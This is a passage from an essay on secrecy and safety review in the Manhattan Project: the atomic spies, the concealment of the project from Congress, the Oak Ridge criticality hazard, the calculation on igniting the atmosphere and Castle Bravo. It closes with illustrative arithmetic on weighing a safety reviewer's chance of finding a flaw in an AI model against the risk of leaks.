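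Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists called the British Mission, did the most damage. He worked on the theory of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. Fuchs could not have done his job without knowing how the weapon worked, and in June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of it. He seems to have known little about the production of plutonium, which was done at other sites, probably in part because of the barriers between sites.

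Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He worked on experiments that tested implosion, so he too could describe the principle from his own work. As a scientist, he could also attend the colloquium and learn what the other divisions were doing.

David Greenglass was an Army sergeant and machinist whose workshop made moulds for the specially shaped explosives in the implosion bomb. He passed on rough sketches of the moulds. Technicians could not normally attend the colloquium, and he understood much less about the complete weapon than Fuchs or Hall did. His is the one case in which Groves's rule worked roughly as intended, because his narrow job limited what he could reveal.

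Tighter compartments would have reduced the loss, but probably not by much. Groves could have closed the colloquium and kept Hall to his own experiments, which would have kept the Soviet Union from learning some of what Hall knew about other people's work. But these steps would not have hidden implosion from Hall or Fuchs. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory found that a simpler design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium, so it made implosion its top priority and many of the staff had to understand it. The Soviet Union could also check Fuchs's account against Hall's, so losing part of one would have mattered less than if it had only one source.

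Open discussion at Los Alamos can't explain all the leaks, because Soviet agents also found sources at Berkeley and Chicago, where the project compartmentalized knowledge as usual. Investigators discovered in early 1943 that Berkeley laboratory employees were passing information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. Within about a year, another Berkeley scientist had told Soviet officials about reactors and chemical data. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI identified him in April 1944.

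Refusing to admit Fuchs would have protected far more secrets than narrowing his work. He had been a Communist student in Germany, and stricter screening might have excluded him for that. But Oppenheimer's wife and brother had also been Communists, and he had given money to Communist-supported causes. In June 1943, an Army counterintelligence officer suspected that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway because he considered Oppenheimer loyal and essential to the project. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs for his political past could easily have excluded the director too.

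The Soviet network was also divided into compartments, which protected Hall. Fuchs and Greenglass used the same courier, Harry Gold, who told the FBI what he knew after his arrest. Hall had a different courier, so Gold could not implicate him. Prosecutors never charged Hall, although by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done.

It is uncertain how much the leaks helped the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Shapin notes that after the war, scientists predicted that other countries might have the necessary knowledge and resources in as little as five years. Most of those scientists did not know about the spying at Los Alamos. The stolen design probably saved Soviet scientists some time, but they still had to find uranium and build plants to turn it into a weapon.

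### Hidden from Congress

The project was much better at keeping Congress ignorant. Its early money came from the Army's general engineering budget, so it didn't have to ask for funds by name. By early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, and Roosevelt agreed that a few legislators would have to know why. That February, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, and the Army's chief of staff briefed three House leaders. In June they or their deputies briefed four senators. Shapin reports that Groves later counted seven members of Congress whom officials had formally told about the bomb, which matches the two meetings.

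The secrecy was meant to guard against Congress as well as German spies. Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had learned of it, as Wellerstein observes, but Congress could have by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, wrote to Stimson about rumours of waste and of a substance so powerful that a barrel of it would destroy Berlin. He threatened to fight the budget and air the rumours in public unless Stimson told him more. Stimson refused, and a colleague helped him persuade Engel to drop his objections in return for a visit to some of the project's outer installations. In May, Engel and four other members spent two days at Oak Ridge. Groves guided them and chose what they saw, and they came home convinced that the money was well spent.

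Harry Truman had tried to investigate the project as a senator, and officials did not tell him about it even when he became vice president. He learned about it after Roosevelt died in April 1945. When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference that July that the United States had a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because his spies had already told him. Groves's system kept the project secret from its elected overseers far better than from the Soviet Union, which, unlike Congress, had people inside the project.

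Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. Project leaders found no sign of Axis spying on their work during the war. But German scientists had decided early on that they could not finish a bomb in time to affect the war, so it's hard to know what difference American secrecy made. The project's existence was also harder to hide than its details. In early 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When security officers looked for a leak, the scientists said they had worked it out themselves.

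### What carries over to an AI project

An AI company could copy the Los Alamos colloquium. It could tell all its safety reviewers what a model's training rewarded and penalised, but leave out the exact settings and the computing time saved. It would have to choose these omissions carefully, because Groves withheld production schedules that Los Alamos badly needed. Reviewers would need a way to ask for a missing number and get an answer sooner than Oppenheimer did. A company's directors and regulators are in much the same position as Congress was. They have a claim to know but usually have no source inside, so compartments can keep information from them even when a spy can still get it.

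The isolation of Los Alamos is much harder to reproduce. AI researchers go home to ordinary cities, share houses with people from other companies and can resign. RAND's highest level of protection includes the possibility of staff living on site, but no leading company has been shown to do this. The fence at Los Alamos did little to stop determined spies but was more useful against casual talk, which is how a valuable training method might leak today. A company without such isolation therefore takes a greater risk when it lets hundreds of people discuss such a method.

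The war also made people willing to keep the secret. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and they mostly complied. Congressional leaders promised silence, and scientists accepted restrictions they would have found intolerable in peacetime. No comparable agreement exists about AI. Some employees of the leading companies think their employers should stop training new models, and some of these employees have talked to reporters. Hall's case shows that not everyone consented to secrecy even during a world war, but an AI company starts with much less consent.

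The Manhattan Project could also draw on a large share of the people in the Allied countries who understood nuclear physics. In February 1942 the Navy objected to clearing Arthur Compton because of petitions he had signed. Bush overruled it, arguing that scientists who already understood the subject might be safer inside the project, where they would be sworn to secrecy and watched. He thought that if a bomb seemed achievable, the government might do well to take in "practically every physicist in the country" with a background in the subject. Giving a critic clearance could then reduce the number of knowledgeable people who were free to talk.

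That reasoning is much weaker for a single AI company. Many of the experts it would most want as reviewers work for its rivals, and others work at universities or abroad. These experts would go on making discoveries of their own, and a reviewer to whom the company gives access to its secrets this year could be working for a competitor the next. The nearest wartime equivalent was the British Mission. Some of its members, including William Penney, went home and built a bomb for Britain.

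## Two safety reviews inside the Manhattan Project

Because of Groves's rule, the people who handled enriched uranium at Oak Ridge didn't know that water could make it dangerous. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the danger by chance. A few theorists had already reviewed a much larger possible danger, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They knew all the relevant secrets, but they had almost no measurements to work from, and very few people could check their work.

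### What Segrè saw at Oak Ridge

The story of the uranium comes mainly from Richard Feynman, who led a small group of theorists at Los Alamos. Decades later, in *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalled that Oak Ridge could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, although Los Alamos kept sending instructions. Emilio Segrè, who ran the radioactivity group at Los Alamos, wanted to go to Oak Ridge to see what was wrong. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place, but Segrè insisted and eventually went.

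As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it that way once they had purified it, and they said they would. When he asked whether it would explode, they were astonished. The Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman put at "20 kilograms or whatever it was", and they knew that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so they concluded that the plant was safe. They didn't know that far less would be enough for a chain reaction in water.

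Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note every place where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely come together, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew there with the secrets strapped to his back.

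Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so each stack made the other more dangerous, and an inspector who judged each room separately could have approved both.

### Why water matters

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. A chain reaction keeps going if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus before it escapes or something else absorbs it. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which this happens. It depends on the material's shape and surroundings and on the neutrons' speed.

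Neutrons leave a split nucleus at roughly 20,000 kilometres per second. A slow neutron is several hundred times more likely than one moving this fast to split a uranium-235 nucleus it meets. Water contains a lot of hydrogen, which is very good at slowing neutrons. A hydrogen nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron, so a collision takes away about half the neutron's energy on average, as when one billiard ball hits another. After about 18 collisions, the neutron is moving no faster than the atoms around it.

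Henry, Mallett and Newlon (1958), in *Basic Critical Mass Information and Its Application*, collected the measured critical masses for one of the Oak Ridge plants. The smallest was 0.84 kilograms of uranium-235, dissolved in water in a sphere 32 centimetres across and surrounded by more water. A dry cube of material resembling uranium hexafluoride, surrounded by paraffin, needed 48.8 kilograms, or 58 times as much. The metal in a bomb is denser and needs less. The amount needed in water is about a twenty-fourth of Feynman's 20 kilograms. Feynman said it was less than a hundredth, which is too low, but the Army's limit was still dangerously high.

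The same measurements support what he said about the wall. Two flat aluminium tanks of uranium, 66 inches apart, went critical together although each held only about 60 per cent of what it would have needed alone.

When a tank of solution goes critical, it releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby, but it does not explode like a bomb. The liquid heats up and bubbles, which usually stops the reaction. Feynman said at one point that the plant would have blown up, which is probably an exaggeration, but he also described the real danger, a reaction that "kills people around".

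### Rules or reasons

Before Feynman left Los Alamos, Oppenheimer named the technically able people who had to be at the Oak Ridge meeting. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant. They all came, but a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give them rules for keeping the plant safe without explaining how neutrons worked.

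Feynman replied that people could not obey a set of rules unless they understood how the thing worked. He then used Oppenheimer's sentence, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility unless Feynman fully informed them. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes and agreed.

The plant had two simple remedies. It could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions, and it could store the boxes farther apart. The Army could have ordered both, but an order about the spacing of boxes might not make a storekeeper consider what was stored in the next room, and it would not tell a firefighter that using water could be dangerous. Henry and colleagues' 1958 edition was the first to approve even limited use of water on fires in their plant's separation equipment. A firefighter who did not know the reason for restricting water would have had to trust a rule that seemed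 absurd.

After Feynman's explanation, the Oak Ridge staff set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign their plants. When he returned a few months later, two engineers took him quickly through the blueprints of a new plant, which they had designed so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman could not read the symbols, so he pointed at one that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right and that they had missed that valve. Feynman swore that this was true. If it was, the engineers could find the flaw themselves once they knew the danger, but they still needed someone to ask about it.

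Feynman gave another example of the benefits of explanation. The Army had sent bright young soldiers to run the calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and in nine months the machine group had finished three problems. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them, and they finished nine in the next three months. The explanation doesn't account for all of this ninefold increase in rate, because Feynman had also replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, and the group had begun running two or three problems at once.

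Other workers did very well without explanations. According to the encyclopedia article *Y-12 National Security Complex*, young women operating the Oak Ridge separation machines beat scientists with doctorates in a production race. The women had been "trained like soldiers not to reason why". They had to keep dials where they were told, and the people who wrote their instructions could foresee nearly everything the job would require. Segrè's discovery concerned something that the people writing the instructions had not foreseen.

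Knowing the reasons did not always keep people safe either. On 21 May 1946 at Los Alamos, Louis Slotin, an expert on critical masses, was showing a colleague how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality. He was holding part of a beryllium shell over the core by hand when it went critical, and the radiation killed him nine days later. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report by a physicist who was in the room. The physicist absolved Slotin of criminal negligence, partly because enough observers "by their silence, agreed to the procedure". The laboratory had forbidden anyone to do hazardous experiments alone after a fatal accident in August 1945, but nobody in the room with Slotin had the job of objecting.

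Malenfant recommends that independent people with experience of similar work review every experiment. He also warns against replacing good practice and common sense with rules that become an end in themselves. Feynman brought the Oak Ridge plant two things it needed, a limit on how much uranium could come together and an explanation that would help staff recognise when the limit no longer applied. Even these measures did not guarantee safety, and in June 1958 highly enriched solution accidentally left an "always safe" container at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and formed a critical mass, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Special Nuclear Materials*.

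### How much of the story survives

Feynman told the story for laughs, decades after the event, and he is its hero. A letter in the journal Nuclear Science and Engineering, *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (Callihan and Snell, 1985), seems to contradict him. The letter concerns K-25, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium by passing a gas through porous barriers. Dixon Callihan, who later directed critical-mass experiments at Oak Ridge, was "confident" that the plant's designers had recognised the hazard early and guarded against it as far as they then could.

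The letter and the story are probably about different plants. K-25 worked with uranium hexafluoride gas. Feynman remembered uranium nitrate, carbon tetrachloride and evaporators, which match the chemical work at Y-12, a plant that separated uranium with magnets. He also mentioned "building 90-207", and Y-12's building numbers began with a 9. Callihan may well have been right about K-25 without Feynman being wrong about Y-12. Callihan was also writing forty years afterwards, and he wanted to credit K-25's managers.

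In a letter on the same page, Arthur Snell admitted that he had overstated his own laboratory's role when he wrote an article implying that it was solely responsible for safety at K-25. Feynman may have exaggerated his part in the same way.

Records from the time support the broad outline. The *K25 Operations Appendix* to the project's official history says the Oak Ridge group had no experience with critical-mass experiments, so it did the first series at Los Alamos under experienced people. By January 1947, three authors at Y-12 had written a secret paper on critical conditions in cylindrical vessels. NCSP's *Callihan NCS Document Inventory 2012* (2012) describes it as an early method of estimating limits for uranium solutions by hand. That fits Feynman's memory of Oak Ridge staff learning to do their own calculations, though it doesn't prove that his lecture was the cause.

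Physicists at Oak Ridge understood slow neutrons, and a few miles from Y-12 they were running a reactor that depended on slowing neutrons down. But the chemists, engineers and managers at Y-12, and the officers who supervised them, were cut off from this knowledge. Senior staff knew that they were separating uranium, but not how a bomb worked. Bill Wilcox, a young chemist at Y-12, had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

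The most important fact was not much of a secret either. By 1940, physicists had reported in open journals that slow neutrons readily split uranium-235. The exact critical masses were secret, and a foreign bomb project would have wanted them. But a competent foreign physicist would have learned almost nothing from the general warning that water makes enriched uranium more dangerous, and that warning could have saved lives at Y-12.

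### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what a bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the Earth.

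Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that the question had caused great excitement. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) publishes the full interview, in which Bethe says he sat down with the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Nitrogen nuclei carry seven positive charges each and repel one another strongly, so very few would get close enough to fuse. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, Bethe said he had never believed in the danger, even at first.

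Oppenheimer took it more seriously. He travelled by train to Michigan to talk with Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) cites Compton's memoir for the two men's conclusion that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. Three years later the project tested the first bomb, in New Mexico, without having made the relevant measurements on nitrogen.

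The fullest early version of the argument is in LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after that test. It treats the problem as a balance of energy, because a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it.

Since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, the three men chose assumptions that made the danger look worse. They supposed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought possible. On those assumptions each nitrogen nucleus produces energy at a rate of

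0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond,

where T is the temperature, also expressed in MeV. Meanwhile, fast-moving electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three men found that this loss was larger than the gain at every temperature they considered.

The margin was smallest at very high temperatures. At about 116 billion degrees (T = 10), the formula gives a gain of 1.3 MeV per microsecond. The loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, so a fairly modest mistake about the X-rays could have reversed the result. But the nitrogen was almost certainly less reactive than they had assumed, and no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. They estimated that doing so would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material. The bomb tested in New Mexico contained about six kilograms of plutonium. According to Wiescher and Langanke,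 a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. In a fireball large enough to trap some of its own X-rays, the electrons would also lose more energy by colliding with those X-rays.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still thought some "less simple mode of burning" was a distant possibility. They wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

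Physicists at Los Alamos had good reason to distrust estimates of unmeasured reactions. In 1945 and 1946, they measured how readily deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse at the energies that mattered for a weapon. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that the reaction was a hundred times as likely as fusion between two deuterium nuclei, and much more likely than anyone had anticipated. That is why it mattered that LA-602 used a worst-case assumption about nitrogen instead of a best guess.

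### Who checked the answer

Before the New Mexico test, the review depended on very few people. Bethe did the first calculation. Teller, who had raised the alarm, chose Konopinski as the main reviewer at Los Alamos and later signed the report himself. Teller also had an interest in the answer, since he wanted to build a much more powerful fusion bomb. Gregory Breit, an expert on the upper atmosphere, also worked on the question, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, but its account mixes up the atomic and hydrogen bombs, so it's unclear which he checked.

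It is also unclear how good the argument was on the day of the test. Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy blog that he has found a reference to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has never seen the report. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was exaggerating the earlier doubt to stress how certain he had since become.

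The people who had done the calculations were much calmer than some of those above them. Bethe said that at the test he was worrying about whether a part he had helped design would work, and that a fire in the atmosphere never crossed his mind. James Conant, one of the officials supervising the project, saw the enormous flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Compton had helped decide in 1942 what to do about the danger, but according to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The fear stayed with Compton, and after the war he talked about it to the novelist Pearl Buck.

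In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures who would win the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Bethe about the government's plan to explode a bomb under water. He worried that the water might ignite. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider any argument for running even a slight risk of so great a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Los Alamos forwarded his letter to Groves. LA-602, which put the calculation in writing, appeared five months later, and Wellerstein wonders whether Bridgman's letter prompted it.

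The measurements came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge built an accelerator partly to test how nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. The physicists found that nitrogen was less reactive than LA-602 had assumed. Then in 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, published calculations showing that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. They calculated that a 20-million-megaton bomb could ignite the oceans only if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, but because the calculations were published, any physicist could check them for mistakes.

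### Three in a million

The figure often quoted as the scientists' estimate of the risk comes from Buck's 1959 article. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck writes that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had shown the chance of vaporising the Earth to be more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975. Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

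Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities but "simply impossible". He was right that LA-602 gives no probability of ignition. The paper compares energy gained with energy lost, and a ratio of 1.6 cannot be converted into a probability without an estimate of how likely the paper is to contain a mistake.

That estimate would matter most in the sum. Suppose one careful calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the catastrophe is possible in one in a hundred of those cases. The risk from a mistake alone would then be ten in a million, more than three times Buck's limit, even if the calculated risk were zero. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few people working in secret could hardly have justified a figure as low as three in a million. To justify it, they would have needed other people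 to look for mistakes, or measurements that made a mistake less likely.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb produced 15 megatons, roughly twice what its designers had expected. The miscalculation led to the country's largest nuclear contamination accident, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014).

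The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily. The neat explanation in many histories is that they failed to see that fast neutrons would also make tritium from lithium-7. On this account, a few cleared experts missed a reaction that another specialist might have caught.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. When they simulated the test with modern weapons codes, reactions in lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. They asked Livermore to check, and Peter Rambo got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how the designers modelled materials under extreme pressure, but they think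 the real cause may never be fully understood.

The designers were ignorant about lithium-7. A Los Alamos paper published on the day of the test gave a value for one way of making tritium from it that was about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. By July, another Los Alamos physicist had calculated a figure close to today's, mostly from measurements that already existed. A lithium specialist could therefore have corrected the number before the test, but that would have improved the forecast only a little.

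The false explanation also persisted inside the laboratory. Bates and Chadwick found it in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular books. People with access to the secrets repeated it for decades, although some of them could have tested it. It was overturned when two people reran the calculation and asked another laboratory to do the same. Outsiders cannot run the laboratories' codes, so the public has to trust the two laboratories. But agreement between two teams that wrote their codes separately is better evidence than a second opinion from inside the first team.

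### Errors inside and between compartments

The error in the Castle Bravo forecast seems to have been inside a compartment, meaning that someone could in principle have found it using only what the people in that compartment already had. The designers needed better data, better models, or a colleague who doubted the ones they were using, rather than a fact that another group was hiding from them. The atmospheric calculation could have gone wrong in the same way. More specialists help with such errors, especially if they use different methods and nobody involved in the original work chose them. But each of them has to learn the whole secret, which increases the risk of a leak. And since nobody knows what went wrong in the Bravo forecast, nobody can be sure that more reviewers would have caught it.

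The error at Oak Ridge came from dividing knowledge between compartments. The chemists were right about their chemistry, the Army was roughly right about how much uranium a bomb needed, and the scientists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons. No one noticed the danger until someone who knew about neutrons saw how the chemists stored their uranium. More chemists at Y-12 with the same briefing would probably have kept wheeling the solution around, and adding theorists at Los Alamos wouldn't have helped because they had no reason to think about storage in Tennessee.

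Fixing an error like this can require much less disclosure. Segrè needed to walk through a plant, and the chemists needed a lecture on neutrons that any nuclear physicist could have given. Neither had to learn everything the other knew. In the Heron example, one sentence from the people who trained the model would have been enough to warn the forty reviewers.

The hard part is knowing who needs which information. Zucker and his colleagues could measure nitrogen without knowing why, because someone who understood the danger had already turned it into a precise question. Nobody had done that for the solution at Y-12. A project with 20 compartments has 190 pairs, and a danger could arise between any two compartments. Checking every pair would take either many meetings or a few people who could see almost everything, and those people would be a spy's best targets. The Manhattan Project does not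 seem to have been checking the pair involved at Y-12 when Segrè arrived to correct a measurement.

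## What an added reviewer finds and what an added reviewer may leak

Whether a project gains from letting one more reviewer into a secret depends partly on how many reviewers it already has, as simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an AI model has one dangerous flaw, and each reviewer has a probability d of finding it, whatever the others do. All n reviewers miss it with probability (1 − d)^n, so at least one of them finds it with probability

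1 − (1 − d)^n.

Leaks work in the same way. If each reviewer has a probability p of leaking the secret in a given year, the probability of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table assumes, for illustration, that each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw (d = 0.1) and a one-in-500 chance of leaking the secret each year (p = 0.002). The last column adds 300 builders who already know the secret and are each as likely as a reviewer to leak it.

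| Reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw | Yearly chance that a reviewer leaks | Yearly chance that a reviewer or builder leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 4% | 47% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 18% | 55% |

Going from five reviewers to 20 more than doubles the chance of finding the flaw and adds three percentage points to the chance that a reviewer leaks. Going from 20 to 100 adds 12 points to the chance of finding the flaw and 14 points to the chance of a leak. The later reviewers add less to detection because the first 20 will probably have found the flaw already, but each of them could still leak.

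Twenty reviewers add only about two percentage points to the leak risk that the 300 builders already pose. A project could offset that increase by withdrawing access from 20 builders who no longer needed it. Reviewers add more risk in a small compartment. Only twelve people knew how Heron was trained, and with the same p their yearly leak risk would be 2.4 per cent. Adding twenty reviewers would raise it to 6.2 per cent.

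### When to admit one more

Suppose a project has m builders and n reviewers. Each reviewer independently has a chance d of finding a given flaw, and each person independently has a chance p of leaking. Another reviewer helps only by finding a flaw that the other n missed, which adds d(1 − d)^n to the chance of finding it. That reviewer also adds p(1 − p)^(m + n) to the chance of a leak, since this is the chance that they leak and nobody else does.

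Let F be the expected loss from a flaw that nobody finds, which is the chance that the model has such a flaw multiplied by the harm it would do. Let K be the loss from a leak. The project should admit the newcomer if

d(1 − d)^n × F > p(1 − p)^(m + n) × K.

This compares one review with one year of leak risk, and assumes that the project fixes whatever its reviewers find.

With 300 builders and the same d and p, the first reviewer adds ten points of detection and about a tenth of a point of leak risk. The twenty-first adds 1.2 points of detection for almost the same leak risk. If F and K are equal, the project should stop at 44 reviewers. If a leak would do ten times as much harm as the flaw, it should stop at 22, and at 100 times as much, it should admit no reviewers. Each tenfold change in the ratio of the two losses moves the stopping point by about 22 reviewers, so a project that can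 only guess at the losses can still get a useful answer if its d and p are roughly right.

The comparison understates the risk of a leak, because reviewers still know the secret after the review ends. If the secret stays valuable for three years, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one of 20 reviewers will leak it in that time, counting any who have left the company. But the benefit would also be larger if they reviewed several models in those years, as they may.

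### How often people leak

Hardly anyone has tried to measure p. The physicist David Robert Grimes made a well-known attempt in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which aimed to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. He started from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

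For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. From that he calculated a yearly leak rate per person. He counted 30,000 people over six years for PRISM and 6,700 over 25 years for Tuskegee, and both gave about four leaks a year per million people. For the FBI he counted 500 people over six years, which gave 245 leaks a year per million people.

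The worked example uses a p of 2,000 per million, about eight times the FBI rate. At the FBI rate, there would be a 7 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 builders leaked in a year, and 20 reviewers would add less than half a percentage point. At the PRISM rate, the builders' risk would be about 0.1 per cent. The argument for admitting reviewers would then be much stronger.

But an AI project can't safely use these rates. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 had known, the same method would give 409 leaks per million instead of four. Grimes deliberately used high staff totals to keep the rate low, so that believers in conspiracies couldn't call it unfair. That suited his purpose, but a company deciding whom to trust with a secret needs to know how high the rate might be.

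His sample could also bias the estimate in the other direction. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so a rate based only on exposed secrets may be too high. The three cases also differ greatly. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal the NSA's surveillance. Nobody knows whether counting too many people or leaving out well-kept secrets distorted the estimate more.

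Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed misconduct at the FBI laboratory, had taken no part in it. Hagen replies that Whitehurst was still an insider, which seems right. Of these insiders, he most resembled a safety reviewer, because he saw other people's work, thought it dangerous and objected. He wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he went public. A reviewer whose warnings go unanswered may be more likely to leak than a builder, but the leak would probably concern the danger and not the training recipe.

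The formula also had a mathematical mistake. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that for a shrinking group, the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction* and said that his main conclusions stood because he had based them on groups of constant size. The new formula still limits the chance of exposure within one year to 63 per cent, however many people know, so it suits small groups better than very large ones. Grimes used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) but kept the lowest of his earlier leak rates.

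### Reviewers who are not independent

The detection formula assumes that every reviewer has an independent chance of finding the flaw. Suppose that 30 per cent of dangerous flaws are invisible to all the reviewers, because none of them may see the training method, and that each reviewer has a one-in-seven chance of finding any of the rest. A single reviewer still finds one flaw in ten. But five reviewers find 38 per cent, 20 find 67 per cent and 100 find 70 per cent, which is the most that any number of similar reviewers can find. A newcomer with an even chance of finding the hidden flaws would add 15 percentage points, five times as much as the last 80 reviewers added.

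Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know that others are checking. If each of 20 reviewers has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, instead of the usual 10 per cent, together they find it about 40 per cent of the time. Five careful reviewers would find it slightly more often and be about a quarter as likely to leak.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviewing it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. They may equally have all missed it for the same reason, such as checking the craft against the same mistaken drawing, in which case using fewer reviewers would not have helped.

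Norman was commenting on an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

One of his reasons was that a new guard might be working for the attackers. Sagan compared this to adding engines to an airliner, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. A spare engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures would be catastrophic in this way. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in a hundred and any one engine can keep the plane flying. The plane then crashes on 1 per cent of flights with one engine, 0.8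 per cent with two and 1.2 per cent with three, so the third engine does more harm than good. The same is true of an added reviewer once the added risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of the added detection.

Sagan also thought that guards, unlike spare engines, would relax if they expected their colleagues to do the work. He argued that managers who feel protected may take greater risks. Two rubber rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the main ring. Their managers first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle was destroyed.

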